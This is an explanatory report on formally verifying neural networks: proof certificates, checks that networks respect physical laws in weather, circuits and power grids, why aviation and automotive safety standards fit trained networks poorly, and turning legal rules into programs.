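*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) tested the method on 180 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, of which Marabou proved 113. The checker rejected parts of some certificates, although Marabou's verdicts were right. Marabou's original checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could lead it to accept a bad certificate. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement, and its developers proved its core reasoning correct. The replacement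 accepted all 90 of Marabou's proofs about a navigation network for a small robot. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the new checker's exact arithmetic makes it slower. Even an exact checker confirms only a statement about real numbers, so it doesn't rule out rounding errors in the robot's own computer.

The main drawback of certificates is their size, because the verifier has to record every split. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, add that verifiers must switch off some of their optimisations while producing proofs, which slows them down. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens the certificates by removing intermediate results that the final contradiction does not need. Elboher and colleagues propose merging similar neurons into a smaller network whose limits contain every output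 of the original. The certificate would then combine a proof about the smaller network with a proof that its limits contain those outputs. They expect this to make certificates much shorter but have not yet measured the reduction.

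## Can a network be shown to obey physical laws?

Physical laws ought to be the easiest requirements to verify, because physicists have already written them down as equations. For example, a frictionless pendulum of unit mass and length has the energy

E = ½ω² − g·cos θ

where θ is its angle from the vertical, ω its angular speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. As the pendulum swings, E stays constant. If a network predicts the pendulum's next angle and speed, anyone can put the prediction into the formula and see whether the energy has changed. So the specification is not missing, as it was for pedestrians. But a network trained on examples of swinging pendulums has no built-in reason to keep E constant.

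### Accurate predictions that break the law

Training reduces the average error, but predictions with a small average error can still drift steadily. Learned simulators usually predict one short step ahead and then take their own output as the next input. Suppose each step adds 0.01% to the energy. The squared relative error is one part in a hundred million, so it hardly affects the loss. But after 1,000 steps, the energy has grown by 10.5%. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel and leave a change of about 0.3%.

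*Prediction Is Not Physics* (Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a course project at Yale, compared accuracy with energy conservation for a thrown object, a pendulum and a weight on a spring. The team trained a diffusion model, which generates its answer by removing noise in stages, to predict how each system's state changes in 0.005 seconds, then ran it for 200 steps, or one second of motion. The predicted paths had a mean squared error between 0.0003 and 0.0064, but the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much along them as along the true paths. This happened even though the team adjusted every step to bring a learned energy function closer to its starting value.

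Those ratios exaggerate the failure. True energy is constant, so its measured variation is only numerical error, and dividing by a number that close to zero gives a huge result. For the pendulum, the predicted energy had a standard deviation of 0.023, while the starting conditions cover energies from −9.8 to 4.5. The deviation is about 0.2% of that range, though it was measured over only one second and in a single training run. The experiment shows that a network can have low error without conserving energy, but it doesn't show that the predicted motion looked badly wrong.

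Weather forecasts are a longer and more practical test. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) applied nine measures of physical consistency to archived ten-day forecasts, one from each day of 2020. In the table, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast are purely learned, NeuralGCM combines networks with a conventional equation solver, and HRES is a physics-based model in operational use. The first three columns give drift in percent per day; for water and energy, this is measured relative to the trend in ERA5. The last column gives the shortest wavelength at which the day-ten forecast has at least half of ERA5's wind energy.

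| Model | Dry air | Water | Total energy | Finest scale kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | +0.0003 | −0.101 | −0.0101 | 112 km |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.270 | −0.0175 | 505 km |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.185 | −0.0023 | 1,127 km |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.018 | +0.0029 | 315 km |

GraphCast's energy drift is less than a quarter of HRES's, so a purely learned model can do better on a conservation test than a physics-based one. But GraphCast also created water, about 1.8% in ten days, and the energy total includes the latent heat of water vapour. Latent heat makes up roughly 2–3% of the total, so the extra water alone should have raised the energy by about 0.004% per day. The total fell instead, so other losses more than offset the gain, which shows that a small drift in total energy can hide errors in its components.

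The last column shows most directly the effect of training a network to minimize average error. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, the mistake adds to the squared error twice, once where the storm was and once where it was forecast. A blurred average of the possible storms has a lower squared error, so training favors it. By day ten, GraphCast's forecasts had lost more than half of the wind energy at scales below about 1,100 km.

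Some of the scores depend on choices that have little to do with the models. The mass of dry air is calculated from surface pressure, which Kasteleyn and colleagues took from ERA5 for NeuralGCM, so its almost perfect score mostly reflects ERA5. NeuralGCM also matches the amount of wind energy at each scale better than HRES does when ERA5 is the reference, but HRES does better when the reference is the analysis that HRES forecasts start from. If a forecast has to retain 90% of the wind energy instead of half, NeuralGCM's finest scale on day ten becomes 2,502 km, worse than Pangu-Weather's 1,668 km.

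A smaller violation is not always better. In hydrostatic balance, the difference in pressure between the bottom and top of a layer of air supports the layer's weight, which ties the layer's thickness to its temperature. The learned forecasts came closer to this balance than ERA5 does, which Kasteleyn and colleagues interpret as another sign of smoothing.

### Penalties in training

The simplest remedy is to add the law to the loss. A physics-informed neural network does this for a differential equation du/dt = f(t, u) with starting value a. The network represents the solution u(t), and its loss is

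average over sample times of (du/dt − f(t, u))² + λ·(a − u(0))²

The first term penalises violations of the equation, the second penalises a wrong starting value, and λ sets their relative weight. Training needs no table of correct answers because it uses the equation instead.

A low loss does not guarantee that the network obeys the equation between the sample times. If the violation du/dt − f(t, u) were equal to sin(100πt), it would be zero at t = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, but large in between. Drawing new random times at each training step makes such a coincidence unlikely, but the samples can still miss a brief violation, and the loss rarely reaches exactly zero.

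Even a small average violation can go with a completely wrong solution. Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, trained networks on an equation for population growth,

du/dt = u·(1 − u/2), u(0) = 0.5

whose solution rises towards 2. The constant u = 0 also satisfies the equation, apart from the starting value. A curve that falls from 0.5 to zero and stays there violates the equation only while it falls. Many training runs did end in wrong solutions until Tanaka and Yatabe added a penalty on unstable ones, which counts against curves that stay near zero.

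They then showed how to get a guarantee from such a network. Two further networks learn a lower curve p(t) and an upper curve q(t), close to the first network's answer, that satisfy

- dp/dt ≤ f(t, p) and p(0) ≤ a
- dq/dt ≥ f(t, q) and q(0) ≥ a

If the true solution touched the upper curve, the upper curve would be rising at least as fast, so the solution could not cross it. The same argument applies to the lower curve, so the true solution stays between the two.

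Interval arithmetic can establish these inequalities, which training alone cannot do. The verification program divides the period into 100 pieces and computes bounds on dp/dt − f(t, p) and dq/dt − f(t, q) over each piece, accounting for rounding error. It splits any piece where the bounds don't settle whether the inequalities hold. The check takes a few seconds, while training takes several minutes.

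For the population equation, 98–100% of attempts succeeded when each curve was allowed to lie at most 1/64 from the network's answer. The rate fell to 13–25% at 1/128, and no attempt succeeded at 1/256, probably because the network's own error was larger than 1/256. The method also handled du/dt = t² + u², whose solution starting from zero provably grows to infinity between t = 1.9375 and t = 2.005.

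Tanaka and Yatabe tested three equations, each with a single unknown. The trapping argument requires that one curve cannot pass another without touching it. With several unknowns, a solution can go around a curve without touching it, so weather models, which have millions of unknowns, would need a different argument.

Penalties can still be useful even though they don't guarantee that a network obeys a physical law. Subramaniam, Durran and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance*, added a penalty for hydrostatic imbalance to a learned weather model. The model's one-step predictions of the height of pressure surfaces became less accurate, but its forecasts beyond about seven days improved. Near the bottom of the atmosphere, the error in one measure of pressure height reached 60 metres about a day later than without the penalty. Within a few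 forecast days, the imbalance in the two lowest layers fell from roughly 0.7 °C to under 0.05 °C, which is lower than in ERA5 itself. Kasteleyn and colleagues treat such low values as a sign of smoothing, but these forecasts improved, so one can't judge a forecast by its imbalance alone.

### Laws built into the architecture

Subramaniam and colleagues had first tried to enforce the balance exactly. The network predicted the heights of the pressure surfaces, and a formula computed the temperatures from them, level by level from the bottom up. The formula sets the average temperature of two neighbouring levels, so an error at one level passes to the next with the opposite sign. These errors and those from the coarse spacing of the six levels accumulated, and the method failed. The ERA5 training data do not satisfy the six-level formula, so a model that obeyed it exactly could not have matched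 them.

Other laws are easier to build in. Suppose a network predicts the change in the mass of air in each of n equal cells. If the program subtracts the average change from each prediction, the corrected changes add up to zero. Total mass then stays constant, apart from rounding, for every input and every choice of weights, so there is no need to prove this with a verifier.

Sulskis and Ravi (2026), in *GENERIC-FNO*, built in two laws at once: energy stays constant and entropy never falls. Their network is a neural operator, which takes a whole field, such as the temperature at every point of a plate, and returns another field, such as the temperatures a moment later. The field u changes according to

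∂u/∂t = L·(δE/δu) + M·(δS/δu)

where E is the energy, S is the entropy, and δE/δu describes how E responds to a small change of the field at each point. The rate at which E changes is the inner product of δE/δu with ∂u/∂t. The operator L always gives a result perpendicular to its input, so the first term adds nothing to that product. The second term adds nothing because M includes a step that removes any component along δE/δu. Energy therefore stays constant, and a similar argument shows that entropy cannot fall.

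In tests, the terms that should vanish were around 10⁻¹³, and advancing time in small steps added only a slight drift. The results were equally good before training, when the weights were random, so passing this test is not evidence that the network has learned any physics.

But E is itself a neural network, trained along with the rest, and nothing makes it equal to the energy a physicist would measure. Many other quantities are also constant, including any function of a pendulum's energy. When Bukowski and colleagues trained networks to find a quantity that stays constant along each path but differs between paths, the quantities they found for the pendulum and the spring had almost no correlation with the true energy.

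In a test with spreading heat, GENERIC-FNO conserved its learned energy but predicted the physical energy poorly. Sulskis and Ravi use half the summed square of the field as the physical energy, which should fall to 14% of its starting value after 200 steps as hot and cold spots even out. In GENERIC-FNO's prediction, it fell only to 89%. The overall error was 0.81, hardly better than the 0.85 for predicting no change at all. The constraint still prevented a worse failure, since the physical energy grew to 41 times its starting value in an ordinary neural operator with twice as many weights. Each figure comes from a single run.

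Sulskis and Ravi trace the slow decay to a normalisation step inside the networks for E and S. The step rescales each field, so the predicted changes do not shrink as the field flattens. Removing it solved the problem in one dimension, but the two-dimensional networks then failed to train. They also warn that the method assumes a closed system. If a heater warmed the plate from outside, the network would still conserve its learned energy almost perfectly, while the real plate gained energy.

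### Proofs for every input

A proof about a trained network can use physical quantities with fixed meanings. Electricity grids are a good test because their limits are explicit. Grid operators have to choose the output of each generator so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, while keeping voltages, line currents and generators within their limits. This problem, AC optimal power flow, is slow to solve exactly because power depends on products of voltages and currents. A trained network can approximate the answer thousands of times faster.

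Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained two kinds of network for four test grids with 57 to 793 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Both kinds take the demand at every bus as input. Power networks choose the generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional solver. The solver balances supply and demand exactly, but it works by repeated trial and correction, which verifiers cannot analyse, so the team could certify only the limits on generator power and generator voltage. Voltage networks predict the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give the currents and power. A verifier can analyse these formulas together with the network, which allowed the team to certify all four kinds of operating limit: active power, reactive power, voltage and line current.

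The proofs cover every combination of demands between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. The networks can exceed the limits, so Giraud and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove an upper bound on the violation. A search program picks a candidate bound and runs the verifier to try to prove that no input produces a larger violation. It then lowers the bound if the proof succeeds and raises it if the proof fails. Giraud and colleagues also used certified training, with bounds that cover the whole range of demands, to produce a second, bound-aware version of each network.

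The table gives the proven maximum violation for the voltage networks, with the largest violation found in 5,000 test cases in brackets. Values are multiples of a fixed reference value for each quantity, and normal voltages are close to 1.

| Buses | Voltage, ordinary training | Voltage, bound-aware training | Active power, ordinary training | Active power, bound-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
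| 57 | 3.44 (0.00) | 0.13 (0.00) | 68.9 (0.10) | 0.73 (0.30) |
| 118 | 1.32 (0.03) | 0.38 (0.02) | 71.0 (1.21) | 2.32 (1.48) |
| 300 | 2.73 (0.13) | 0.37 (0.08) | 171.9 (3.80) | 17.2 (3.70) |
| 793 | 53.0 (0.01) | 0.35 (0.05) | 3,820 (0.75) | 4.66 (0.76) |

The true worst case lies between the two numbers in each cell. Bound-aware training cut the proven maximum by factors of 3 to 800, but the violations found on test data stayed about the same and in some cases grew. So training may have mostly made the network easier to bound tightly, with little change in how it behaves. Tighter bounds are still valuable, since an operator can't act on a guarantee that voltages will be wrong by at most 53 times their normal value.

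The bound-aware network for the 57-bus grid provably never exceeds a line-current limit. On the larger grids, the proven maximum violation fell by a factor of seven or more but stayed above zero. A possible voltage violation of 0.35 is still far too large for real use, as Giraud and colleagues partly concede. They point out that operators can cap generator settings at their limits but can't directly set voltages and line currents, which follow from the physics.

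Several bounds probably remain loose, partly because the verifier had only a few minutes for each limit. Products of voltages and currents are also hard to bound. Giraud and colleagues blame these products for violations that remained in the proofs for voltage networks even when they shrank the range of demands to almost nothing. The formulas can also amplify errors. On a line with very low impedance, a voltage error of 0.01 can produce a current error of about 50.

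The proofs do not cover the physical law itself, which requires the power arriving at each bus to equal the power leaving it. A voltage network can predict voltages that imply a different demand from the real one, and Giraud and colleagues measured this mismatch only on test data. On the 793-bus grid, total active power balanced to within about 1% because surpluses at some buses cancelled deficits at others, but the mismatch at individual buses averaged 15% for active power and 28% for reactive power. Ordinary training on the same grid gave weaker guarantees but smaller mismatches at individual buses, about 11% and 18%.

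### A certificate for each answer

A checker can examine each output as it arrives instead of proving something about every output in advance. For some equations, it can bound the error without having the right answer.

A small circuit shows how. A 1-ohm resistor leads to a junction, from which a 1-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor run side by side to the other end. Suppose that nobody has worked out the total resistance. Two physical principles limit it from either side:

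- Apply 1 volt and guess the voltage at the junction. Any wrong guess gives more power than the circuit really uses, and so too low a resistance. A guess of 0.5 volts gives 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.583 watts, so the resistance is at least 1/0.583, or about 1.71 ohms.
- Send 1 ampere through and guess how it divides at the junction. Any division that conserves charge gives at least the true power, and for 1 ampere the power in watts equals the resistance in ohms. An equal division gives 1 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 2 watts, so the resistance is at most 2 ohms.

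Both guesses are wrong, but the true value, 1.75 ohms, has to lie between the two results. Better guesses bring the limits closer together.

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) applies the same idea to an electrode touching heart tissue, where the voltage and current vary from point to point. A solver must supply a voltage field that has the prescribed values on the electrode and the ground, and a current field that conserves charge exactly. If the solver supplies only the voltage, a second program can add the current. A small independent checker confirms these conditions and computes the two limits in interval arithmetic, so rounding cannot invalidate them. The checker needs no access to the solver's code or to a network's weights.

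To test the checker, Dovelos planted five one-line bugs in a correct program that Claude Opus 5.5 had written to compute an impedance, whose true value is about 93.95 ohms. Engineers often check a simulation by repeating it on finer grids to see whether the answer settles. All five faulty programs passed that test, because a program that solves the wrong equation can still settle on a wrong answer.

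| Bug | Reported impedance (ohms) | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | Rejected: wrong boundary values |
| Only the bottom of the electrode has a voltage | 390.9 | Rejected: wrong boundary values |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 | Refuted: must be 88.62–93.98 |
| Weighting for circular symmetry missing | 0.393 | Refuted: must be 40.34–93.98 |
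| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | Refuted: must be 93.90–93.98 |

The first bug is the most dangerous because it makes the answer wrong by only about 0.2%, which no engineer would notice from the number alone. Five bugs are too few to estimate how often the checker would catch others.

The same checker works for networks. Dovelos trained two small networks to combine stored solutions, with weights that depend on the ratio of the conductivities and, in one network, on the electrode's length. The certified interval was at most 0.0021% wide in 18 tests inside the training range and between 0.3% and 25% wide in 14 tests outside it. All 32 intervals contained the true impedance. For comparison, Dovelos computed conformal intervals, whose width comes from the errors on held-out examples and which should contain the true value 90% of the time. These contained it in 17 of the 18 tests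 inside the training range and in none of the 14 outside it. Unlike conformal intervals, the certificate does not assume that new cases resemble the old ones, because it depends only on the output being checked.

A valid certificate can be too loose to be useful. A neural operator that predicted the voltage at each grid point had a typical error of 0.36 millivolts on a 1-volt field, yet its certified intervals for the impedance were more than a thousand times as wide as the impedance. The bound depends on how steeply the voltage changes, and some grid cells were only a billionth of a metre thick, so an error of 0.1 millivolts across one of them creates a false electric field of 100,000 volts per metre. Dovelos moved the output to a mesh without long thin cells, changed the training loss to match the error that the certificate measures, and enlarged the network. The intervals were then 0.57–0.84%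 wide in all 12 tests inside the training range, but outside it they could be up to 42 times as wide as the impedance.

So far, the certified neural operator offers little advantage over a conventional solver. Predicting and checking one answer takes about 1.4 seconds, while solving the equation conventionally and checking the result takes 1.8 seconds. The conventional result also has an interval at least 200,000 times narrower. The time saved could be greater in three dimensions, where solving takes much longer. The bound requires a linear problem that doesn't change over time, so it doesn't apply to weather forecasts.

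### The equations and the world

Penalties, architectures, proofs and certificates all concern written equations, which may not match the real system. Dovelos's specification sets the conductivity of heart tissue at 0.25 siemens per metre and that of blood at 0.7, and the checker can confirm the impedance calculated from these values to seven digits. If both conductivities were 10% lower in a particular patient, the real impedance would be 104.4 ohms instead of 93.95. The certificate would still be valid, because it bounds only the error in solving the stated model. Dovelos leaves it to experiment to determine whether that model describes real tissue.

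The other methods have the same limit. The power-grid proofs assume fixed electrical properties for every line, so they no longer apply to the real grid if a storm brings a line down. Tanaka and Yatabe's curves enclose the solution of the growth equation, whether or not any real population follows it. Engineers have to compare an equation with measurements to find out whether it fits the world, and they can measure only some of the conditions that a proof covers.

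## Why do engineering standards written for code not fit trained networks?

Most software standards prescribe how a team must write and check its program, whatever the program computes. Unlike a law of physics, they give engineers no equation to check a network's outputs against. The best known of these standards is aviation's DO-178C, which an international committee published in 2011. Authorities in the United States and Europe accept it as the way to show that airborne software is fit to fly.

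### From requirements to lines of code

Under DO-178C, a team starts with requirements for the whole system. From these it derives high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and then low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), the standard requires the most critical software to have documented links, in both directions, between system requirements, high-level requirements, low-level requirements and code. An inspector can follow these links forwards to see which code implements each requirement and which tests check it, or backwards to see why each piece of code exists.

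In the loan program from the beginning, the line that compares payments with 40% of income traces back to the bank's rule. A second programmer added a line that refuses anyone with a monthly income above 20,000, which doesn't trace back to any requirement. Zietsman notes that such code counts against whoever is seeking approval for the software, even if it works correctly.

Testing gives the team another chance to find that line. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If every test applicant earns less than 20,000, the added refusal never runs. The engineers must then explain why it didn't run, and will find either a missing test or a line that should not be there. This method works because different behaviour in hand-written code usually comes from different lines.

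The amount of checking depends on the worst effect that a failure could have:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every branch, and each condition in a decision must be shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | Every branch |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Every statement |
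| D | Minor, such as a slightly higher workload | No structural coverage required |
| E | None | The standard sets no objectives |

### Full coverage from a single test

Trained networks don't fit this scheme because their intended behaviour emerges from their training data, and nobody can link a weight to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make this point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

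Declaring the weights themselves to be the low-level requirements would not make the scheme work. The program that runs the network would pass easily, since every line carries out an instruction to multiply, add or apply ReLU, but nobody could say which of the bank's requirements the weight 0.84 in the credit-score network serves. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the same gap, in which a machine has developed the low-level design and people can't trace it directly to what the function needs. An inspector also can't look for the equivalent of the fraud line, because no weight has a stated purpose.

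Structural coverage becomes almost meaningless. In outline, this code evaluates any ReLU network:

```
for each layer:
    for each neuron:
        z = weighted sum of inputs + constant
        if z > 0: output = z
        else:     output = 0
```

The only decision in the code is ReLU, which all neurons share. An applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 93 (in thousands) turns the first two hidden neurons on and the third off, so this one test exercises both branches and coverage is 100%. Bezzecchi and colleagues also note that a single test case can reach full coverage. The network wrongly refuses the applicant with an income of 5 and the same savings, but testing that applicant runs the same lines.

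A stricter measure could count each neuron as a separate branch. An applicant with an income of 12 and savings of 1 turns the second neuron off and the third on, while the first is on for anyone with any income or savings. By this measure, the two tests together cover almost everything that can occur. Both scores (92.79 and 12.06) are close to the applicant's larger input, so the network appears to work. Even testing every combination of neuron states could miss this error, because the approved applicant and the refused one produce the same combination.

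### Assurance of the learning instead of the code

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described a replacement, which it calls learning assurance, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). Learning assurance is a series of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance adds a second V, in which the team trains and verifies a model before anyone implements it, so the drawing becomes a W. The W came from an earlier joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing machine learning for aircraft, according to their *CoDANN II* (2021).

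The applicant starts by writing the usual requirements for safety and function and defining the operational design domain, the declared conditions in which the network has to work, such as ranges of altitude, weather and camera blur. Experts review whether those ranges are correct and complete. The applicant also writes requirements for the data's origin, accuracy and labelling, and for how fully the data represent the domain.

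The team then collects, labels and cleans the data, and divides them into three sets. It uses the training set to determine the weights, the validation set to choose between versions, and the test set for the final check. In safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. EASA expects records that let an inspector trace each data set to its source and repeat every operation on it.

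Showing that the data are complete is harder. EASA suggests, as one method, dividing the domain into boxes and counting the data points in each. Ten conditions with ten ranges each make ten billion boxes, most of which would stay empty. For images, the agency concedes that a list of conditions may be too shallow, because nobody can specify every possible background.

Before training, the applicant describes the architecture, the loss function, the starting values and the expected performance. A further objective, LM-04, is to state a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network can do on new inputs than on the examples. EASA gives a classical formula from statistical learning theory:

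gap < √( (d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N )

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different patterns networks of this architecture can fit. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. Suppose d is also 13,000, though it may well be larger, and δ is 1%. With a million examples, the error rate in service could exceed the error rate in training by 26 percentage points. Narrowing that gap to a tenth of a point would take more than 200 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and points instead to bounds calculated from a large separate test set.

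For small collision-avoidance networks, Christensen and colleagues avoid the formula. They compare each network with its table at every grid point and store the correct answer wherever the two differ. This leaves no generalisation gap on the grid, but the method requires a complete table of correct answers.

The applicant has to record how the loss fell during training, how well the network did on the validation set, and what any later pruning or rounding changed. The applicant also has to show that the training results are reproducible.

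To verify the trained model, the applicant measures its performance on the test set and shows that every requirement has been tested, so coverage refers to requirements instead of code. Further tests add sensor noise, fog and snow, inputs from outside the domain, and inputs designed to mislead the network. EASA calls formal methods promising for this step but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, as most robustness proofs in use today are. If the results lead the team to improve the network, the test set may lose its independence, and the team may have to collect a new one.

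Finally, the team freezes the weights and converts the network for the aircraft's computer. DO-178C applies to most of this step because the software only has to do arithmetic that the weights fully specify, though graphics processors still need their own guidance. The team then reruns the test data on the converted network and explains any difference, as Valot and colleagues did with their margins for an aircraft-weight network.

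Learning assurance uses the word "traceability" differently from standards written for code. It means tracing the deployed network back to a training run and a set of data, so an inspector can find out which photographs the network learned from.

### Rules and a standard in draft

Issue 02 is guidance for early applicants, not law. EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, respond to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal, also unpublished at that time, is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

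In June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI, and advanced automation that may operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). Christensen and colleagues report that it also splits the generalisation objective into a guarantee given in advance, for which the theoretical bounds are still too loose, and a check of the finished network.

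Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through a joint committee that EUROCAE and SAE International formed in 2019. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft of August 2025 covered only supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) with frozen weights, in software up to level C. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The accompanying reports, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027.

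### What regulators have accepted

EASA will not initially accept trained networks at levels A and B, and it accepts networks trained without labelled examples only at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee responsible for ED-324 has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

The clearest case of acceptance is at level D. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company submitted the network's design, intended conditions, training data and test results to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The company and the FAA then recorded in an issue paper, a document for settling novel questions case by case, how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The network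 had to meet all the usual requirements for its level. Pilots can ignore its advice, and it can presumably be tested against the older algorithm.

At level D, however, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor links between code and low-level requirements, so the objectives that a network can't meet don't apply. Konstantin Dmitriev, Johann Schumann and Florian Holzapfel argued in 2021 that a low-criticality network could meet every objective of the existing standards, given certain assumptions about how its developers work. The Collins case supports their argument but doesn't set a precedent for level C, where inspectors expect to trace code and measure coverage.

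### Cars, machines and medical devices

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, which has similar rules for traceability and coverage. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A camera network that misses a pedestrian in fog may have no malfunction in this sense, because every line of its code ran as written. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as designed but not well enough.

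ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Like EASA's guidance, it includes requirements for data and for verifying trained models. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years.

ISO 26262 descends from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, whose 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any but the lowest of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is less restrictive and sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing safety standards. Class II can't fully meet them, but developers can compensate with other methods, such as extra tests or monitoring. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. The hand-built Luhn network, whose proof covers every card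 number, might qualify as Class I, while a trained pedestrian detector would probably be Class II at best. The report only gives advice, but in 2025 the responsible committees were drafting a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Medical regulators have focused on what happens when a manufacturer retrains a network. Retraining can change every weight, so the evidence for the old version doesn't automatically hold for the new one. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review for any significant change to a device. Since 2022, the law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan instead, and the agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. The central idea, according to Zietsman, is that the manufacturer specifies in advance which types of change the algorithm may undergo and what performance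 would trigger a new submission. The plan also includes a test procedure and a risk assessment for each update.

Approving a change control plan means approving a procedure for producing networks and a test that each new network must pass. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that in aviation, by contrast, a change to the platform that runs the network requires an analysis of which objectives to reassess.

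### Does a good process make a good network?

ISO/PAS 8800 has developers combine their evidence in an assurance argument. Other industries speak of an assurance case or safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for every claim. A small part of a case for automatic braking might look like this:

- Claim: the car brakes in time for pedestrians on city streets in daylight.
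  - Claim: the network detects 99.9% of pedestrians within 40 metres.
    - Evidence: results on 50,000 test pictures.
    - Evidence: records of where the pictures came from, showing that they represent the streets and that training used none of them.
  - Claim: the network in the car gives the same answers as the tested one.
    - Evidence: a comparison on the car's own computer.
  - Claim: after a detection, the car stops within the available distance.
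    - Evidence: brake tests.

This layout helps a reviewer find weak points. For example, if the team took all the pictures in summer, those pictures do not represent the streets in January, and the claim about detection is unsupported.

A safety case can also mislead if its writers assume its conclusion from the start. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who compiled it had assumed the aircraft was safe.

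A related objection to learning assurance is that records of careful work don't establish what a network does. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the deployed network. Tanaka and Yatabe's experiments with a population equation support the objection, because many of their training runs settled on a wrong solution even though nobody had departed from the procedure.

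DO-178C also relies heavily on process. No test campaign has shown directly that level A software keeps catastrophic failures as rare as regulators expect, about one in a billion flight hours. But trained networks have little service experience in aircraft, while DO-178C has decades of it. Reviewers also can't find mistakes in a network by reading its weights, as they can by reading code.

The objection is weaker against records about data. A detection rate of 99.9% means little if the test pictures were also in the training set, and examining the network does not reliably reveal whether they were. So the claim about detection in the braking example needs test results to describe the network's behaviour and records to show whether those results are likely to hold on the street.

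The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the deployed model and show that it meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that these requirements should cover: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. SAE International and EUROCAE also describe ED-324's approach as performance-based, and they equate safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error.

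Accepting some error departs from DO-178C, under which a known wrong output is a defect that the team must correct or document. A detector required to find 99.9% of pedestrians can miss one in a thousand and still meet that requirement. This holds even if everyone it misses uses a wheelchair, unless a separate requirement covers wheelchair users.

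## Can legal rules be turned into properties that a verifier can check?

Some legal rules can be turned into formulas almost word for word, but others have to be interpreted first. For example, many countries forbid firms to put disabled people at a disadvantage without good reason, so a carmaker whose detector misses wheelchair users may be breaking the law. A verifier can check for this only after someone has decided what counts as a good reason and written the rule as a formula.

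### Statutes written as programs

Tax and benefits rules are the easiest to translate because they consist mostly of amounts, thresholds and dates. In 1986, Sergot and colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a logic program. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) describes more recent projects, including one in the Australian state of New South Wales, which has begun to translate some of its rules into code.

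Such laws usually state a general rule and then add exceptions. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko designed the programming language Catala around this pattern. Suppose a law grants 150 euros a month for every child, cuts this to 75 if the household earns more than 80,000 a year, and raises it to 300 if the child is disabled. A Catala program checks the exceptions first. If exactly one applies, the program returns the amount for that exception, and if none applies, it returns 150. If a household earning more than 80,000 has a disabled child, both exceptions apply and the program reports a conflict. The law gives neither exception priority, so the programmer has to ask a lawyer.

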